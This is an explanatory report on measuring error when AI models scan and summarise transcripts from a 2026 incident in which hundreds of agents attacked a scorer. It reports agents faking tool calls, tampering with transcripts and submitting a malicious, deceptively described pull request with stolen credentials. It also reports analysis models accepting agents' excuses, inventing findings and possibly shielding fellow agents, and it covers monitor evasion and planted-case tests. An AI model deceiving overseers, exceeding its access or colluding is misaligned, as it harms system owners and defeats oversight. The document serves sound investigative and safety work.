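Suppose a message board holds 70,000 messages, about as many as the agents posted in July, and 700 of them matter to an investigation. The prevalence, or share of all messages that matter, is 1 per cent. A scanner's recall is the share of those 700 that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of the other 69,300 that it flags by mistake. A scanner with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent would sort the board like this:

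| | Matters | Does not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 1,386 | 2,016 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 67,914 | 67,984 |
| Total | 700 | 69,300 | 70,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are relevant, here 630 out of 2,016, or 31 per cent. The scanner wrongly flags only one irrelevant message in 50, but the board holds 99 irrelevant messages for every relevant one, so more than two thirds of the flags are wrong.

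Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The scanner classifies 97.9 per cent of the messages correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would classify 99 per cent correctly.

Precision also changes from one collection to another, even if the scanner's error rates stay the same. If 10 per cent of the messages mattered, this scanner's precision would be 83 per cent, but it falls quickly when relevant messages are rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a scanner with 90 per cent recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. If 0.1 per cent of the items break the rules, about half of the scanner's flags are false and the measured prevalence is 90 per cent too high. An investigator who tested a scanner on transcripts chosen for signs of an attack, such as OpenAI's first 285, could not expect the same precision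 on a broader set.

### Correcting a raw count

If investigators know both error rates, they can work back from the share of items flagged to the true prevalence. Let *p* be the share flagged, π the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Real cases contribute *r*π to the flags and other items contribute *f*(1 − π), so

*p* = *r*π + *f*(1 − π), and therefore π = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

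In the example, the scanner flags 2.88 per cent of the board. The formula gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is the correct 1 per cent. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade text.

Correcting for a model's errors can change an estimate substantially. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a model to search 2,977 British police incident logs for signs that someone involved was vulnerable. The model found evidence of mental ill health in 29.4 per cent of the logs. After a correction based on human review, the estimate fell to 22.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 19.4 to 26.7.

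In other cases the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) scanned skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents, for security weaknesses. Its scanner flagged 26.1 per cent of the skills. On 200 skills with known answers, it caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 8 of the 137 safe ones. Correcting for these errors moved the estimate only to 26.5 per cent. Even so, the error rates imply that about one flagged skill in six was safe, and the formula corrects only the total, not the list of flagged skills.

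For rare behaviour the correction becomes unstable, because it subtracts one small number from another of similar size. Suppose investigators measure the false-positive rate in the example by checking 500 irrelevant messages, and find that the scanner flagged ten of them. Their estimate would be 2 per cent, which is the true rate, but the exact 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 to 3.6 per cent. Using the lower rate, they would calculate that about 1,500 messages matter. Using the upper rate, they would get a negative number, so they could not rule out that there are none.

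*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) has this problem because it uses a model to find harm to pregnancies in police reports of road crashes. According to the paper, the corrected count is meaningless at a prevalence near one in a thousand unless the model almost never raises a false alarm. The paper therefore applies the correction only to reports that an earlier stage had picked out. This is sensible, but the estimate then leaves out any case the earlier stage missed.

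The study's false-positive rate also looks too low. The study gives it as 0.000, with an interval of zero width, based on 174 reports that people had checked. Even if all 174 had been harmless and the model had judged every one correctly, a true rate of 1.7 per cent would still be possible.

Low recall can also make a scan undercount problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that checked the work of agents handling transactions, and found that it caught only about 20 per cent of known types of defect. If such a checker flags one case in ten, the true rate could be from 29 to 56 per cent, depending on the assumed error rates. This range is only illustrative, because the study measured recall for types of defect, not for individual steps. In one test the checker flagged nothing, so there was no count to scale up. A scan that finds no examples is therefore weak evidence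 that none exist until someone has measured the scanner's recall.

### Looking for what the scanner missed

Investigators can estimate precision by reading a sample of the flagged items. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed cases are among the unflagged items, which investigators would not otherwise read. They usually read a random sample of those as well.

Suppose an investigator reads *n* unflagged messages and finds none that matter. The miss rate *m* is the share of all unflagged messages that matter. At 95 per cent confidence, its highest plausible value solves (1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives approximately *m* = 3/*n*. If the investigator reads 300 messages, the miss rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. The example has 67,984 unflagged messages, so the scanner could have missed about 680 that matter. It found 630, so its recall could be as low as 48 per cent.

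To rule out a miss rate of 0.1 per cent, the investigator would have to read about 3,000 messages without finding one that matters. That would limit the number missed to about 68 and put recall at 90 per cent or more. In the example, the scanner actually missed 70, and a sample of 300 would have a 73 per cent chance of containing none of them. An investigator should therefore expect a clean sample of 300 from this scanner, and also from a somewhat worse one.

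Lawyers face the same problem when they have to hand over the relevant documents from a very large collection, and they call the check an elusion test. According to *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of electronic evidence specialists, the test is supplementing or replacing older validation methods. One reason is that when relevant documents are rare, a random sample of the whole collection has to be very large to contain enough of them.

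The parties in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.* disputed such a test. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the "null set", the documents that the search had not returned or that reviewers had marked as irrelevant. The defendants proposed instead that the two sides talk if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that whole categories of documents were missing. The plaintiffs had the better argument, at least on the statistics, because the defendants' plan would have required them to give a reason for thinking that documents they had not seen existed. Outside investigators are in the plaintiffs' position when a developer searches its own logs and hands over the results.

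An elusion test can still overestimate recall if it is the only check. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns of this and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked as relevant and those they marked as irrelevant. In the example of the 70,000 messages, someone who knew that the scanner had missed 70 but assumed that all 2,016 flags were correct would calculate a recall of 97 per cent instead of 90.

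The elusion rate is also bound to be low when relevant items are rare. A scanner that flagged nothing would miss all 700 relevant messages, yet they would make up only 1 per cent of the unflagged pile.

The legal test is harder to apply to agent transcripts. A lawyer can usually judge a document in minutes, but a transcript from the July incident may run to millions of tokens. A lawsuit can also go ahead with most of the relevant documents, whereas a claim that no agent did something is false if the scanner missed one that did.

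### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Investigators can estimate how common a behaviour is without a scanner by labelling a random sample of records by hand. A method called prediction-powered inference improves this estimate by also using the scanner's labels for the remaining records.

Suppose people read 1,000 messages drawn at random from the 70,000 and find that 12 matter, or 1.2 per cent. The scanner has flagged 33 of the same 1,000, or 3.3 per cent, but only 2.88 per cent of the whole board. By chance, the sample contains more flagged messages than it should, so it probably also contains more that matter. The method adjusts for this:

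estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate on the whole board − flag rate in the sample).

The number λ sets the size of the adjustment. With λ = 0, the scanner has no influence and the estimate stays at 1.2 per cent. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.78 per cent, but so many of this scanner's flags are false that the full adjustment would roughly double the variance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a refinement, PPI++, that chooses λ to minimise the variance. For this scanner the best value is about 0.31, which gives an estimate of 1.07 per cent.

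The adjustment gives a modest gain here, lowering the variance by about 27 per cent, as much as having people read 1,380 messages instead of 1,000 would. If the scanner's false-positive rate were 0.1 per cent instead of 2 per cent, 1,000 human labels with the adjustment would give an estimate as precise as about 5,200 without it. The method helps more when the scanner is more accurate, and a well-chosen λ limits the harm from a poor scanner to very little.

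One practical advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out, is that researchers can in principle measure a scanner's error rates once and reuse them for other models, provided the scanner makes errors at the same rates on each model. Prediction-powered inference needs new human labels from each collection but does not rely on that assumption. It is therefore the safer choice after an incident, when the agents may be behaving in ways that no earlier test covered.

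### Building a validation set

To measure error rates, investigators need a validation set, a collection of items for which people have established the right answer. A simple random sample is a poor choice when the behaviour is rare. In the example, 1,000 random messages would include about ten that show the behaviour, and if the scanner caught nine of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its recall would run from 55 to nearly 100 per cent.

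Dubois and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, in which researchers draw a set number of items from each of several groups. The groups should cover every category the scanner can assign, successful and failed runs, and both high-confidence and low-confidence classifications. If the scanner reports only positive cases, researchers also need to sample the items it did not flag. For very rare behaviour, they can first run a broader scanner and label what it finds, or write artificial examples.

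A stratified sample over-represents some groups, so researchers have to weight the results. Suppose they read 1,000 flagged messages, of which 312 are relevant, and 1,000 unflagged ones, of which one is relevant. Without weights, the scanner's recall appears to be 312 out of 313, or 99.7 per cent. But each flagged message in the sample represents about two on the board, and each unflagged one represents 68. With those weights, the scanner found about 630 relevant messages and missed 68, a recall of 90 per cent.

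Weighting cannot fix a sample that researchers chose for convenience. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* explains that if the scanner makes most of its errors on certain kinds of item, a validation set with too few of those items gives the wrong error rates. A correction based on those rates is also wrong.

#### Human labels

One careful rater may be enough for an objective question, such as whether a command failed. For a matter of interpretation, such as whether an agent meant to deceive someone, Dubois and colleagues advise using several raters, who will often disagree. Ideally, raters should not know what the scanner decided or what result the researchers expect. Researchers who check their own scanner should also put the items in random order.

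Without such precautions, a rater who knows the scanner flagged a passage may look for reasons to agree, which would make the measured precision too high. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar danger in law. Its method compares machine-assisted review with full manual review, using a sample chosen to favour neither.

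Dubois and colleagues say it is still an open question how large a validation set should be. For their refusal scanner, they chose a quarter of their transcripts and report results on 400 items. A single researcher labelled these, because refusals are fairly objective. The scanner was 99.0 per cent accurate across four categories and had an F1 score of 0.998 on the simpler question of whether the agent refused. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *r* as 2*Pr* / (*P* + *r*), so it is high only if both are high. The scanner in the message board example would have an F1 score of 0.46.

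These scores are excellent, but it is unclear which model they belong to, because the guide names GPT-5 as the scanning model and then gives the score for Claude Sonnet 4. After reviewing the results, the researchers also widened their definition of an indirect refusal and checked the new scanner against the validation set again. This is a good way to improve a scanner, but a score on examples that helped to shape the definition is likely to be too high. A fair final test needs examples that the researchers did not use to make the changes.

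It matters which model a scanner uses because different models can respond differently to the same instructions. Dubois and colleagues advise validating the whole scanner again whenever the model changes. In August, Wijk and colleagues used two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and also GPT-5.6 Terra, and error rates measured for one would not necessarily have applied to the others.

### Two judges and a blind check

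*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, November 2026), which followed much of this advice, tested four models as customer-service agents in a simulated bank. A program compared the agents' recorded actions with the bank's rules and found violations in 287 of 3,120 episodes. Two language models from different families then read the actions alongside the messages to customers and marked every message in which an agent denied something it had done.

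Both judges found such a denial in 26.1 per cent of the violations. In the typical case, an agent cancelled a credit agreement after the deadline. When the customer asked for an exception, the agent replied that the deadline had passed and it could not cancel. Someone who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. A scanner that looks for concealment therefore has to compare what an agent wrote with its tool calls.

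The two judges agreed on 98.4 per cent of the episodes, but this is less impressive than it sounds because most episodes contained no false statement. Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The judges' kappa was 0.84, which implies that they would have agreed on about 90 per cent of episodes by chance. Huyut then labelled 100 episodes without knowing which model had produced them or how the judges had answered. On denials, Huyut's kappa was 0.81 with one judge and 0.92 with the other.

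That is good evidence that the judges could recognise a denial, but weaker evidence that they found nearly all of them. Of the 100 episodes, 50 came from the large group that neither judge had flagged. Even if none of those 50 had contained a denial, up to 6 per cent of the episodes in that group could still contain one. The author was the only human rater, and the two judges were also among the four models being tested, so they were partly judging their own work.

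The rule for combining the judges also made a large difference. On its own, the more liberal judge found denials in 41.3 per cent of the violations. Huyut reported the stricter figure as the main result and called the size of the effect approximate, partly because a scripted question from the customer may have prompted the denials.

The study also shows how people and models can share a mistake. The first labelling sheet and the first instructions to one of the judges both omitted an identity check that the bank's software had already done. This caused errors in judging whether agents had claimed actions that never happened, and Huyut had to correct nine of the human labels. Until then, the human and the judge might have agreed only because both lacked the same information. Repeating the scan would not have helped either. A second run on 311 episodes reproduced at least 99.4 per cent of the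 labels, but Pilditch and colleagues point out that stable answers can still be wrong.

A third type of label, for messages that misled customers about the status of a request in some other way, failed the human check. Agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of at most 0.09, and Huyut did not interpret those results. Without the check, the results for this label would have seemed as reliable as the others.

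### Errors in the August 2026 sweeps

Wijk and colleagues did not publish the precision or recall of their twelve sweeps, but their report contains enough detail to judge some of the likely errors.

The sweep for agents that thought about alerting humans returned ten hits, of which three to six were real. Its precision was between 30 and 60 per cent, a wide range because some cases were hard to judge even after a closer look. If each hit came from a different transcript, the model wrongly flagged at most seven of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 0.5 per cent. Even this low rate produced about as many false hits as real ones, because the behaviour was so rare.

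The investigators could discard the false hits, but they do not describe any sample of the unflagged transcripts. If the sweep found only a fifth of the real cases, as the checker in *Catching One in Five* did, the true number would be 15 to 30 agents, or about 1 to 2 per cent. The finding that agents very rarely considered alerting a human would still hold, but a single missed case would disprove the finding that none went on to do so.

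Wijk and colleagues could compare one sweep, for tampering, with cases they already knew. It missed several transcripts with faked tool calls, including that of the agent that founded the message board. This agent had tested a fake by running a command that should have printed two words, and the output began with a third word that the agent had planted. Wijk and colleagues think the model doing the sweep had difficulty because much of the tampering took place in background programs.

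Investigators can easily test a sweep's recall by checking how many known cases it finds. They can collect these cases whenever they find an example by other means. If a sweep finds 16 out of 20, its recall is probably near 80 per cent, though this estimate may be too high if the known cases are easier to spot than the rest. In August the investigators reported only that the sweep had missed "several", which isn't enough information to estimate how many faked transcripts remain.

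Some findings from the earlier visits rest on very small samples. To learn whether agents understood that the attack was outside their task, the investigators often scanned 10 to 30 transcripts drawn at random from the 285 they then had. They found no agent that had concluded the attack was allowed. With 30 transcripts, this result is compatible with up to 10 per cent of agents having thought so, and with 10 transcripts, up to 26 per cent. The many agents that explicitly called the attack out of scope are better evidence that agents understood this.

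#### Definitions and categories

Two estimates of the share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts, about 20 and 50 per cent, used different definitions, so no statistical correction can settle which is closer. An investigator who publishes only one such figure should explain what the other definition would have included.

The investigators merged the project categories for tampering with transcripts and tricking the scorer directly, which a validation set might have made unnecessary. If people had labelled a few hundred messages from the two categories, the investigators could have estimated how often the model mistook each category for the other and corrected the totals.

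The motive labels most needed such a check, because they support the disputed claim that the agents were mainly targeting the scorer, and the investigators had no time to inspect them closely. An analysis agent put the share of agents with this motive at around 60 per cent, but its error rates are unknown. If it recognised 90 per cent of the agents with this motive but also gave the label to 40 per cent of the others, the corrected share would be (0.60 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40), or 40 per cent. If it mislabelled only 10 per cent of the others, the corrected share would be about 63 per cent.

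The 100 labelled agents all joined in the busiest hour, so even perfectly accurate labels might poorly represent the other 600 or so, including those that started the attack.

The investigators checked the text rules that sorted messages by type by reading samples of the messages each rule had accepted and rejected. This is the right way to find both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected messages, but they published no error rates from the check.

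#### Which figures are lower bounds

Several of the published counts are minimums, but others are probably too high or could be wrong in either direction.

| Published figure | Likely error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At least 96 transcripts with faked tool calls | Too low | The sweep missed known cases |
| At least 20% of agents interested in tampering | Too low | The model applied the criteria narrowly |
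| 3 to 6 agents that considered alerting a human | Too low, if wrong | The investigators removed false hits but did not measure misses |
| 5,855 shared files | Too low | A few hundred more are probably among the uncategorised entries |
| 3,146 automated log messages | Too low | The rules covered only some of the formats |
| 24,778 messages addressed to a particular agent | Too low | The rule was strict |
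| 351 messages from trip-wires | Too high | Most are probably false positives |
| About 110,000 messages in the context database | Too high | It includes duplicates and failed posts |
| About 700 agents in the attack | Could be either | No published error rates |

The last of these figures is still one of the safest, because errors distort the count of a common behaviour much less than that of a rare one. If the sweep for the attack had the same error rates as the scanner in the message board example, the corrected number of attackers would be about 770. Those rates would have made the raw count of messages that matter nearly three times too high.

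## When the AI assistant's own judgement misleads the investigation

Investigators can use known error rates to correct a count, such as the number of agents that joined the attack, but these rates are less help with an account of what one agent did and why. An AI system selected and summarised many of the episodes in the August report before any of the three investigators read them, and a summary can mislead even when a scanner has flagged the right passage.

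Wijk and colleagues used analysis agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and often directed large nested groups of sub-agents. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that a single analysis agent could read only a tiny fraction of the data, and that agents may struggle to get informative work from their sub-agents. He semi-jokingly called the effort a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", slang for low-quality AI output.

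### Taking the agent's side

One agent in the July incident used stolen credentials to submit a malicious pull request, or proposed code change, to a private Hugging Face repository. Owners use a pull request's title and description to decide whether to accept it, and this agent described its change as temporary network diagnostics. The investigators considered the analysis agent's account of the episode substantially misleading because the analysis agent did not state plainly that the pull request was malicious and deceptive.

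A second analysis agent then reviewed the episode and suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying. It argued that the agent under investigation had approval from the message board and may have believed that it had the repository owner's approval too. This review made the account less accurate, because the board consisted of other agents that had no authority over Hugging Face's code, and many of them were taking part in the same attack.

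This mistake arose after the scan, in a model's explanation of what the behaviour meant. Checking the scanner's labels would not have exposed it, because the sweep for agents deceiving humans had correctly picked up submissions of this kind.

In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" and says that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. He considers this its main weakness. The agents' private vocabulary also caused trouble. For example, they called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its flag by a route they thought the scorer would reject. A reader who doesn't know this will struggle to see why a poisoned agent wanted to alter its transcript. Wijk says that by the end the investigators felt conversational in the agents' language.

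OpenAI's models are probably not the only ones that accept agents' explanations too readily. Anthropic's monitor flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the agent's mistaken reasoning than when staff had removed that reasoning. In both cases, the reviewing model seems to have accepted an explanation written by the agent it was supposed to judge.

Some passages are ambiguous even to a careful reader. One agent reasoned that a different way of loading its code would look less suspicious, but did not say to whom. An analysis agent argued from the context that this meant an automatic filter, not a person, and it may have been right. Wijk and colleagues listed the case among their examples of agents trying to avoid detection by humans, but included the analysis agent's objection in a footnote so that readers can see the interpretation is open to dispute.

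The investigators worry that credulity may have made the agents look less deceptive, more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The agents wrote about their work as if they had teams, owners, deadlines and rights of veto, and in some cases these arrangements did function. In another case, an agent announced a high-stakes plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. A summary in the agents' own terms would describe this as a working veto system.

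### Inventions, gaps and buried findings

Another analysis agent compared two sets of transcripts and reported several differences that did not exist. Such a mistake is especially dangerous when an investigation's data keeps growing. The investigators revised their account each time OpenAI supplied more transcripts, and an invented difference could easily be mistaken for a real finding from the new data.

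Missing data is harder to notice than a false claim, because a chart drawn from half the records can look as complete as one drawn from all of them, and it contains no suspicious statement for a reader to check. When an analysis agent made an early draft of one of the report's figures, it left out a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

A write-up can also omit a fact that readers need. An agent called KAM1196A was pressured by another agent to shut down its own target program, an experiment that might help the group but would almost certainly make KAM1196A fail its task. The analysis agent did not make clear in its account whether it had confirmed that the experiment took place. The investigators added the episode to their report after leaving OpenAI's offices, where the transcripts had to stay, so they could write only that KAM1196A appeared to have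 decided to go through with the experiment.

Important findings could also be hard to find in the analysis agents' output, because the agents wrote far more than the investigators could read and often failed to put the most important findings first. Greenblatt says the output often lacked key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. The agents' poor selection of findings may have helped delay the team's understanding of some central points, though the incomplete transcripts were also a major cause.

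The novelist Robin Sloan, in *digital pantograph*, points out a drawback of delegated reading that would remain even if every answer were accurate. A model given a list of questions about documents returns answers to them, whereas a person who reads the documents also comes away with new questions. The August work partly supports this, since the investigators found the faked tool calls while following up a sweep for something else. However, an analysis agent with a very open instruction did find real conflicts between agents, so delegated reading can produce some new leads.

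METR had seen poor judgement in AI agents before. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and information from four AI companies. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but they did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or modelling adversaries.

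The August errors fit this pattern. An analysis agent can test a program by running it, but it has no similar test for whether it has chosen the ten most important events from a thousand transcripts. METR gathered the May evidence before evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and that evidence did not come from incident investigations. The August errors therefore suggest that the weakness persisted in a later model and also affects incident investigations.

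Wijk and colleagues found that better instructions reduced the problems somewhat. They still believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors and written more useful reports. Nobody tested this, but the mistake about the board's approval supports their view, because avoiding it required no specialist knowledge.

### Using a model that took part in the attack

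GPT-5.6 Sol had a conflict of interest as well as poor judgement. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that Sol was one of the models that cooperated in the hacking, so some of the transcripts it analysed came from copies of itself.

Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the AI assistant had lied or deliberately misled them. AI agents sometimes lie, and this model had worked with other agents on activity it knew to be unwanted. Reading the transcripts might also have made collusion more likely, since they contained many pages of agents helping one another. The investigators noticed no specific case of lying in the analysis, but they are not confident they would have detected one.

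Either a credulous model or a model protecting a fellow agent could have written the misleading account of the malicious submission. The investigators saw no evidence of intent to mislead in either analysis agent's work. This is consistent with ordinary error, but two summaries are too few to tell the explanations apart.

The conflict of interest affects some findings much more than others. GPT-5.6 Sol reported much that reflected badly on the agents, including the attack by about 700 of them and the faked tool calls, so it clearly was not hiding everything. The conflict casts more doubt on the finding that agents rarely reasoned about deceiving humans, because a few omissions by the model could have produced it. Wijk and colleagues warn specifically about that finding. OpenAI's researchers told them that separate monitors for severe deception had found nothing notable in the transcripts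 scanned so far, but those scans were unfinished and came from the company under investigation.

In METR's May findings, agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks to finish or appear to have finished. METR knew of no egregious attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. An analysis agent asked to search a thousand transcripts might therefore be more likely to exaggerate how thoroughly it had searched than to protect the agents it was reading about. Investigators can check for this in the analysis agent's own transcript. If it reports that it searched every file, its tool calls should show the searches.

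Some readers thought the conflict should have disqualified the model. In the comments on *brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of the report posted on LessWrong, one reader argues that the method would fail catastrophically if the models really were scheming together. Another replies that even without a scheme, a general bias towards collaboration could make the investigation go wrong.

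The first objection seems right about the method's limits, since the investigators say they were not robust to deception by their analysis agents. But using AI was still the better choice because they had only six days, and they say a similar investigation without AI help would have been completely infeasible in that time. With people alone, they would have understood a small part of the incident better and known almost nothing about the rest, including how the agents' large projects fitted together.

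That argument justifies using AI, but not this particular model. Commenters asked whether the investigators could have used Anthropic's Claude or an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. They got no clear answer, and the published report doesn't give one. OpenAI might reasonably have refused to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. It would have had less reason to object to running an open-weight model on its own computers, though connecting one to the investigators' tools would have taken some of their limited time.

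Greenblatt expects the problem to get worse. He lists four things that made this investigation easier than later ones may be:

- The agents reasoned and communicated in natural language, whereas future models may do much of their reasoning in internal numerical states that people cannot read.
- The incident was huge, but future ones may involve even more activity, such as teams of agents running entire companies.
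- The agents were not generally much more capable than humans.
- The investigators had no strong reason to expect their analysis agents to sabotage the work.

He also thinks that incidents are becoming harder to understand, and that better models are not helping enough to make up for it. This incident was not easy to follow even though the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they studied. His judgement is based on close experience of one case rather than a measured trend, and the trend could reverse if new models turned out to be much better analysts.

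### Are newer models better analysts?

*How good are slop-vestigators?* introduces MessageBoardAuditBench, a benchmark from late 2026 based on the OpenAI agents' use of a German-language wiki as a message board. Human researchers had published the wiki's logs with a report on what happened. The benchmark's developers removed the researchers' analysis from the logs, gave the logs to twelve models, and measured how much of the human report each model could reproduce.

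Each model had to work out what had happened and why, and write a report of up to 3,000 words. It worked alone, without web access or sub-agents, for 10 minutes, 30 minutes or two hours, and made three attempts at each length. Another AI model graded the reports. Seventy per cent of the score depended on how many of 38 findings from the human report the model covered, and the other 30 per cent on how well its opening summary conveyed the overall story.

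| Model | Score with two hours |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.4% |

More capable models generally did better, but the newer GPT-6 Astra scored ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it left out findings it had discovered. When the developers asked for a longer report of 5,000 words, GPT-6 Astra's coverage of the findings rose by six percentage points, twice the next largest gain among the models they tested this way. An investigator who read only its short report would have missed these findings, much as the August investigators risked missing findings buried in very long reports.

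The top score is also hard to attribute to one model. All three of Claude Opus 5's two-hour attempts switched to the older Opus 4.8 partway through, because Anthropic's models sometimes refuse this kind of task. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every time, so the developers left it out of the ranking and used it as the grader.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29 per cent after 10 minutes and 38.8 per cent after 30, but GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did worse with two hours than with 30 minutes. With only three attempts at each length, chance could explain some of these differences.

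A model gets no credit for a correct finding that the human researchers missed, and the scoring has no separate penalty for invented findings, so the scores do not measure the share of a model's claims that are true. The grader's marks also call for some caution. They came within 0.1 of the developers' own in 26 of 30 cases, but the developers had already seen the grader's marks and adjusted some of theirs.

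The benchmark also leaves out some of what made the August work difficult. The wiki logs contain no chains of thought, so a model cannot be swayed by an agent's private reasoning. The set of records is fixed, so a model never has to notice that transcripts are missing and ask for more. The developers suspect that current models are not very good at asking for more information, but expect that they would do well at checking specific claims. This suggests that choosing what to investigate and report is harder.

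#### A test for loyalty

The developers also looked for signs that models protect the companies that made them. OpenAI's models covered the six findings about where the swarm came from and how OpenAI responded less well than other models did. They were also less likely to suggest that the agents came from inside an AI company. The developers then made a second version of the logs that pointed to Anthropic, changing company names, model names and the internet addresses of the agents' computers.

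A model that was shielding OpenAI should have been more willing to name the culprit in the altered logs than in the real ones. OpenAI's models as a group scored about the same on both. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 15 per cent on the real logs to 24 per cent on the altered ones, but the developers found no statistically significant loyalty to a particular company. OpenAI's models may instead be more reluctant to accuse any company on uncertain evidence.

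In the discussion below the post, the developers put the chance of a deliberate cover-up at around 5 per cent on average. They find it odd that OpenAI's best models did not raise the possibility of an internal deployment when weaker models, such as Claude Sonnet 5, did. One commenter suggested that GPT-6 Astra might have recognised its own writing style despite the new names. The developers think this is unlikely. They considered testing it by paraphrasing all the messages, but decided this would be expensive and hard to do well.

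Whatever the cause, an investigator who used only OpenAI's models would have been more likely to overlook a central hypothesis. Investigators therefore have a practical reason to include a model from another developer, even if they doubt that models are biased towards their own developers.

### Matching the remedy to the error

#### Claims linked to source passages

Links to evidence are most useful for catching claims that an analysis agent has made up. If an agent claims that two datasets differ, it should point to passages or counts that show the difference, so that an investigator can look them up. For this reason, Greenblatt's team asked its agents to set out their arguments with evidence. The team also checked the most important claims by hand.

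A link gives weaker protection against credulity, because the passage is real but the model misinterprets it. A person who opened the malicious submission and compared the code with its description could have seen the deception, but many passages in the July transcripts made little sense without a lot of surrounding text. Links also can't show what an agent left out.

Checking totals works better for finding missing data. The bars in a chart of all the non-file messages that the text rules identified for the week should add up to 70,288. A program can report any shortfall without interpreting the messages.

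#### A second model and an opposing reader

A model from another developer is the best available protection against collusion, because it did not take part in the attack and has less in common with the models that did. It is also unlikely to make up the same false details. It may still accept claims too readily, as Anthropic's monitor did, and if it works from a dataset the first model prepared, it will miss whatever that dataset leaves out. Investigators should therefore give it the original records rather than the first model's summary.

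Telling a model to argue the opposite addresses credulity more directly. In August, asking a second agent to review the malicious submission produced a more lenient judgement. An investigator could instead ask for the strongest case that the agent was deceiving Hugging Face, with supporting passages. In this case, the answer would probably have mentioned the stolen credentials and the false description. But a model told to do this will usually produce a case even against an innocent agent, so a person has to compare both arguments with the transcript. This method also works only on episodes that someone has already noticed.

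#### Repeated runs and agreement

Repeating an analysis can expose careless mistakes. If an analysis agent reports a difference between two datasets in only one of five runs, it probably invented the difference or gave too much weight to a few examples. Repetition may also reveal findings that a single report missed. It does little to expose a consistent bias, since a model that accepts an agent's excuse once is likely to accept it again.

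Agreement between several models is weaker evidence when they share a reason for being wrong. Suppose three models each mistake a deceptive submission for a harmless one 30 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would misjudge the same submission in only 2.7 per cent of cases (0.3³).

Now suppose that 20 per cent of the deceptive submissions come with an excuse that persuades every model, and that each model independently misjudges 12.5 per cent of the rest. Each model still misjudges 30 per cent of the deceptive submissions (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.30), but all three are now wrong together on about 20 per cent of them (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125³). Adding ten more models that fall for the same excuse would not bring this below 20 per cent.

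Models can share errors because they learned from similar text, received the same badly worded instructions or lack the same records. Changing the instructions can reveal some of these shared causes. The Transect software from Pilditch and colleagues helps users test whether labels change when the categories are renamed but their definitions stay the same. If the labels change, the names are influencing the results.

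Transect can also have a verifier model review and revise labels with low confidence or low agreement, plus some chosen at random. The random ones are important because a mistake that every model makes confidently would not be selected for low confidence or low agreement. The verifier is also a model and could make the same mistake, so a person should read some of the random cases too.

#### Planted cases

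Planted cases let investigators measure errors of judgement because they know the right answer in advance. They already tested their time estimates this way, by hiding known readings. To test whether the analysis agent is too credulous, they could add deceptive submissions with plausible excuses to copies of real transcripts and count how many it calls deceptive. They should also include harmless submissions, since an agent that called everything deceptive would otherwise get a perfect score.

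To test whether the analysis agent invents findings, investigators could split one set of transcripts at random and ask it how the halves differ. Chance will create some small differences, but a confident claim that the halves show different kinds of behaviour would almost certainly be false. To check for missing data, they could add a few distinctive records to the input and see whether these appear in the output. They could also plant an obviously important event, such as an agent contacting a human, and check whether the analysis agent puts it near the top of its report.

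Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty about an analysis agent's accuracy. If the agent correctly describes 19 of 20 planted deceptions, the exact 95 per cent interval for its success rate is 75 to 99.9 per cent. Real cases may also be harder than planted ones, particularly if the test writers share the investigators' assumptions about what deception looks like.

Planted cases are a better test of competence than of honesty. A model that makes innocent mistakes should make them on planted and real cases alike, but a model that protects other agents could answer honestly whenever a case looks like a test. Investigators can make planted cases harder to recognise by basing them closely on real transcripts, but they cannot be sure that the model will not recognise them.

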